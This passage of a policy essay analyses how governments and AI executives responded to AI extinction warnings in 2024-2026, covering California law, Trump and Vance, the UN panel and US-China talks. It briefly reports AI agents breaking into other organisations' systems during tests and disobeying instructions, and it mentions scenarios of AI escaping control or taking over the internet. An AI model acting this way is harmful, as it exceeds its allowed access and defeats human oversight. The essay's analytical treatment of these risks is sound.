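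A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, if more than 50 people could die or the damage could exceed $1 billion. Experts still disagreed about extinction, but an expert group that Newsom appointed had recommended more transparency. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The group only needed to agree on a measure, which is much easier than agreeing on the size of the danger. The new law also cost companies less, which could explain equally well why Newsom signed it.

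By then the American federal government had changed its tone. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also told the audience to ask whether safety rules requested by a "massive incumbent" would benefit the public or the incumbent. His main arguments were therefore about rivalry and the self-interest of those giving the warnings. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three days later Britain, under a new government, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its emphasis from protecting humanity towards crime and national security, though the science had changed little.

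### The warnings of September 2026

The argument intensified on 9 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

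The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Several people with relevant experience supported it:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.
- Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more worried.
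- Paul Christiano, the former head of safety at the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). A typical respondent in the AI Impacts survey put the chance at 5% within a century.

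These statements are good evidence that fear of extinction is common inside the leading companies, which outsiders had often doubted, but weaker evidence about the danger itself. Senior staff at Anthropic may be more worried because they have seen more, or because worried people were more likely to join the company early and stay. The supporters also chose to speak, and nobody counted the colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong.

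On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Recent incidents gave his warning some basis. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests.

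Amodei asked governments for independent oversight of how companies develop models, rules for the whole industry and a worldwide agreement on regulation, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, although their companies compete with his.

### How the Trump administration replied

On 10 September a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win, and he estimated its lead over China at about a year.

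That estimate weakens his argument. If Chinese companies were a year behind, American ones could pause for a few months and stay ahead. Trump might reply that a pause is hard to end or that the estimate could be wrong. But the argument about rivals is strongest against proposals for one country to limit itself alone, and Amodei had asked for a worldwide agreement.

In Ireland three days later, Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. On 14 September, he called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" on social media and compared it to the investigation of his campaign's ties to Russia, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But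 he implied that AI companies could do harm when he said, in the same series of posts, that his administration had stopped them from doing bad things.

None of these remarks cites scientific disagreement. Trump could have quoted LeCun or Ng, as an official looking for a respectable excuse probably would have, but he denied the danger outright and talked about China. His treatment of climate change suggests that more agreement among AI researchers would not have persuaded him. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world", although climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing it.

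Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also dismissed Coxon's warning, describing it as "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet" and saying it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and contact with the government could reduce the harms. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports a dispute with Anthropic that gives a reason to be careful about his motives. Michael had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with the company, which wanted extra safeguards on military uses of its models. After the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

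On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The government was willing to use exceptional language and powers about AI when it thought a company's restrictions endangered the military. This national securitization shows that the administration did not object to treating AI as a security matter.

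Vance was more moderate. "It's something that we're concerned by," he said when reporters asked about calls for a pause, but he wanted to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China. He thought Congress and the White House should agree on the rules, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He also found it strange that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, which felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not think Americans "should be scared of anything", according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026).

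At the end of the month, after the White House had met technology executives, Vance complained about "doomerism". He said many Americans imagined Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. But according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, he also warned that the most powerful models already created serious cybersecurity risks. This was a version of the argument that other harms come first. His version is awkward because the summer's incidents were cybersecurity failures in which AI agents disobeyed instructions, so the nearer and more distant dangers overlap.

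Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, came closest to a scientific objection when he told CBS that the predictions were irresponsible and not based on science (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at 0%. Huang is not a government official, and his company would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also preferred existing laws to new ones for AI.

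Huang's figure contradicts Hinton's less than it seems to, because Huang was talking about the next four years, and Hinton and Hubinger about the next ten. But Huang's demand for science applies to his own forecast too, since nobody has a method that could show the probability is exactly zero.

| Speaker | Main reasons | What the speaker wanted to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak, 2023 | Experts disagree; evidence is lacking | Humanity, but without new laws |
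| House of Lords committee, 2024 | Other harms come first | The British public and economy |
| Members of Congress on SB 1047, 2024 | Evidence is lacking; other harms come first | California's public and economy |
| Newsom, 2024 | Evidence is lacking; the bill covers the wrong models | California's public |
| Trump, 2026 | A rival would win; the danger is a hoax | The nation |
| Michael, 2026 | The fears are exaggerated; markets can help | The nation and its military |
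| Vance, 2025–2026 | A rival would win; the warners are self-interested; other harms come first | The nation |

Officials appealed to science more often in the earlier statements and to rivalry more often in the later ones, partly because the speakers were different. The British and Californian politicians were not leading a race with China, and Trump might have called the danger a hoax in 2023 as well. The list is also a small selection of prominent statements, so it cannot show how often officials in general gave each reason.

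### Who gains from the warnings

Vance's suspicion has many supporters on the left. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (April 2026) argued that AI executives exaggerate a future danger so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, seem small and only the companies seem able to control what they have made. He described this as the reverse of an older tactic. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and other industries later copied them.

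Oil companies paid people to spread doubt about climate change after independent scientists had described its dangers, whereas some AI companies are themselves warning of a danger that some independent scientists doubt. Others also criticised the industry's warnings after Coxon's resignation. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

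Kayser-Bril's main political evidence is about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the Statement's sentence about extinction, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence is suggestive, but the warning need not have shaped her positions on regulation. Politicians who had never mentioned extinction also wanted lighter rules, because they feared that Europe was falling behind. The Act adopted in 2024 includes duties for the most powerful general-purpose models that were absent from the Commission's 2021 proposal.

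Kayser-Bril also points out that Musk signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause but did not pause himself. That is a fair reason to doubt Musk, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed the letter, so they were not hypocritical in continuing. Kayser-Bril suggests that executives may have agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting, but thinks it more likely that they simply noticed how powerful the story was. This is much weaker evidence of motive than the oil industry's 1998 plan.

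The charge also has contradictory versions. Kayser-Bril thinks companies warn of extinction to escape regulation, while Vance thinks they want to be regulated, presumably because rules would burden smaller competitors, though IANS notes that he did not say what the companies would gain. On the same day, Trump asked why the companies wanted rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would bankrupt them, asking for it would seem to work against their interests. Each version might be true of a different company or a different rule, but a theory of motive is not very informative if it can account for both seeking and avoiding regulation.

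This criticism fits Coxon particularly poorly. He told Axios that he left two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic, so he gave up a direct interest in its value. He may still have wanted attention or a reputation for courage. Hinton and Bengio do not depend on the AI companies either, and Bengio has been asking for a ban on the product those companies most want to build.

People who deny the danger also have interests. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes Huang saying this about the AI leaders, although his own company would lose sales if they slowed down. In the ozone and climate disputes, the companies that made the dangerous product mostly argued against the danger. AI companies are on both sides, so an official cannot tell who is right by looking at who profits.

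However, the charge is more useful than scientific doubt to an official who does not want to act, because suspicion of the people giving the warnings can persist even if surveys, assessments and new experiments reduce the doubt. To someone who thinks like Vance, each additional executive who agrees with Amodei makes the request for regulation look more suspicious.

### The UN Panel and a headline

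Some scientists who take AI's risks seriously disliked the tone of the September warnings. Joëlle Barral, a member of the UN's scientific panel and an executive at Google DeepMind, responded to Coxon and others on 21 September at an event during the General Assembly. She said scientists should invest in research and learn the limits of their knowledge, and that spreading fear did not help much.

Co-chair Maria Ressa wanted people to stop choosing between a story in which killer robots destroy everything and one in which the risks do not matter. She thought the truth was more complicated. Her co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, separated what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can reasonably infer, and said that experts still disagreed about the inferences.

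The French news agency AFP published its report as *Facts Over Fear* (2026), with a headline about the Panel warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. On 23 September the Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, published *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (陈, 2026), its own version based on AFP's reporting. The title means roughly "UN experts refute AI 'doomsday' claims".

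Nobody in the Global Times article refutes Coxon's warning. Barral objected to fear as a way of communicating, Ressa rejected both complacency and doom, and Bengio said that the question was open. Earlier that month, the Panel had refused to treat uncertainty about loss of control as reassurance. The article's text is fairer than its headline because it reports all three speakers, but it changes Coxon's claim. He wrote that AI developers believe the technology "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Chinese wording most naturally means that they believe it will, which is much easier to refute. The article ends with Huang's 0%, so that the head of a chip company seems to confirm what the UN's scientists had said.

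AFP's headline was more accurate, though it presented a few people's remarks as a warning from a 40-member panel. Neither headline mentions that the co-chairs take the risks seriously. In Koehler's experiments, a pair of comments was enough to make readers see less agreement than there was. Here scientists disagreed only about how to talk about the risks, but readers of the headlines could easily conclude that they disagreed about the facts.

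This does not show that Beijing wanted to play down the danger, because one editor may have chosen the headline and other Chinese officials sounded alarmed. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had warned in an article that foreign powers could use AI to threaten China's social order. He said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model made them dangerous to the country's critical infrastructure. Like the Pentagon, he treated AI as a threat to the nation. He also called it "the main battleground for global technological competition", which is close to what Trump was saying.

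### The Security Council

The European Commission differed from both capitals in September by calling for global rules on AI before Trump and Xi Jinping met. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments and companies to act urgently on "unprecedented risks". The Security Council scheduled a meeting on AI for 23 September. French diplomats had told reporters about it on the 14th, the day of Trump's "HOAX" post.

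In securitization theory, a place on the Council's agenda would matter a great deal if it led to action, because the Council can order states to act, but a meeting alone matters less. The Council had first discussed AI in July 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres warned that "potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead". China's ambassador compared AI to a runaway horse. Russia's representative questioned whether the Council should discuss the subject at all, and said it needed a "professional, scientific, expertise-based discussion that can take several years".

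Disagreement among AI researchers does not explain why Russia wanted to keep AI out of the UN Security Council. Russia vetoed the 2021 draft resolution on climate and security, even though scientists agreed that people were warming the planet and Russia accepted this. It may sincerely believe that the Council is the wrong place for both subjects.

The United States has objected in the Council on grounds of sovereignty. When the Council debated AI again in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance". This objection fits none of the five kinds of reason. It would apply even if the danger were certain, and it is consistent with the American refusal to back the second *International AI Safety Report*. Because the United States has a veto, its objection also limits what any scientific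 finding could achieve at the UN.

### What went ahead anyway

Despite the dismissals, governments took several steps in the autumn of 2026 that suggest they did not think the risks were imaginary. Trump met Xi in September, and the two countries announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement came within weeks of Trump's claim that Xi had promised to do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way.

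The two leaders talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China said AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But none of the written statements after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

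On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

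| Step | What it would do | Whose safety its terms emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September | Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents | Both nations, against a shared danger |
| Trump–Xi talks, November | Unspecified "joint guardrails" | Humans in general in the Chinese account; Trump had earlier stressed winning |
| Paris Call, November | Outside testing and shared alerts | People in all countries, through ordinary precautions |
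| Guterres's appeal, November | A global framework with independent oversight | Humanity |
| Bills in Congress | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models | Mainly the American public |

Only Guterres clearly spoke for humanity as a whole, and he has no army, budget or legislature to make governments listen. China's phrase about human control comes next closest to doing so. It could express a fear that AI could escape everyone's control, but it could also mean that officers should approve air strikes. An incident channel is useful to two governments that fear an accident or each other's reaction to one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, and each still put its own survival first.

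Experts had not reached agreement before any of these steps. Bengio said on 21 September that they still disagreed, and governments went ahead that same week and in the following months. The summer's incidents, the warnings from inside the companies and the coming summits explain the timing better than a shift in expert opinion does. The steps therefore count against the view that disagreement blocks all action. But they imposed little burden. None required anyone to stop training a model, and governments can abandon most of them without breaking a law. The aerosol bans of the 1970s showed that governments will act on disputed science when the burden is small, so the autumn's agreements are weak evidence about what they would do if it were large.

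Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing one of the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

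A power to limit the growth of capabilities is close to the international control that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thought would need securitization, but it would be domestic and Congress would grant it by ordinary legislation. The sponsors do not have to persuade their colleagues that AI could kill everyone, because a senator could vote for the same regulator while fearing only hackers or biological weapons, or wanting to hold companies responsible for their products.

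Party politics may matter more than the science to the proposals' chances of passing. Democrats attacked the administration's resistance to regulation during the midterm campaign, and Republicans who support a bill now have to disagree with a president who called the danger a hoax. The proposals are also slow compared with the warnings that prompted them. In September, Amodei spoke of a possible disaster within six months to a year, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it.
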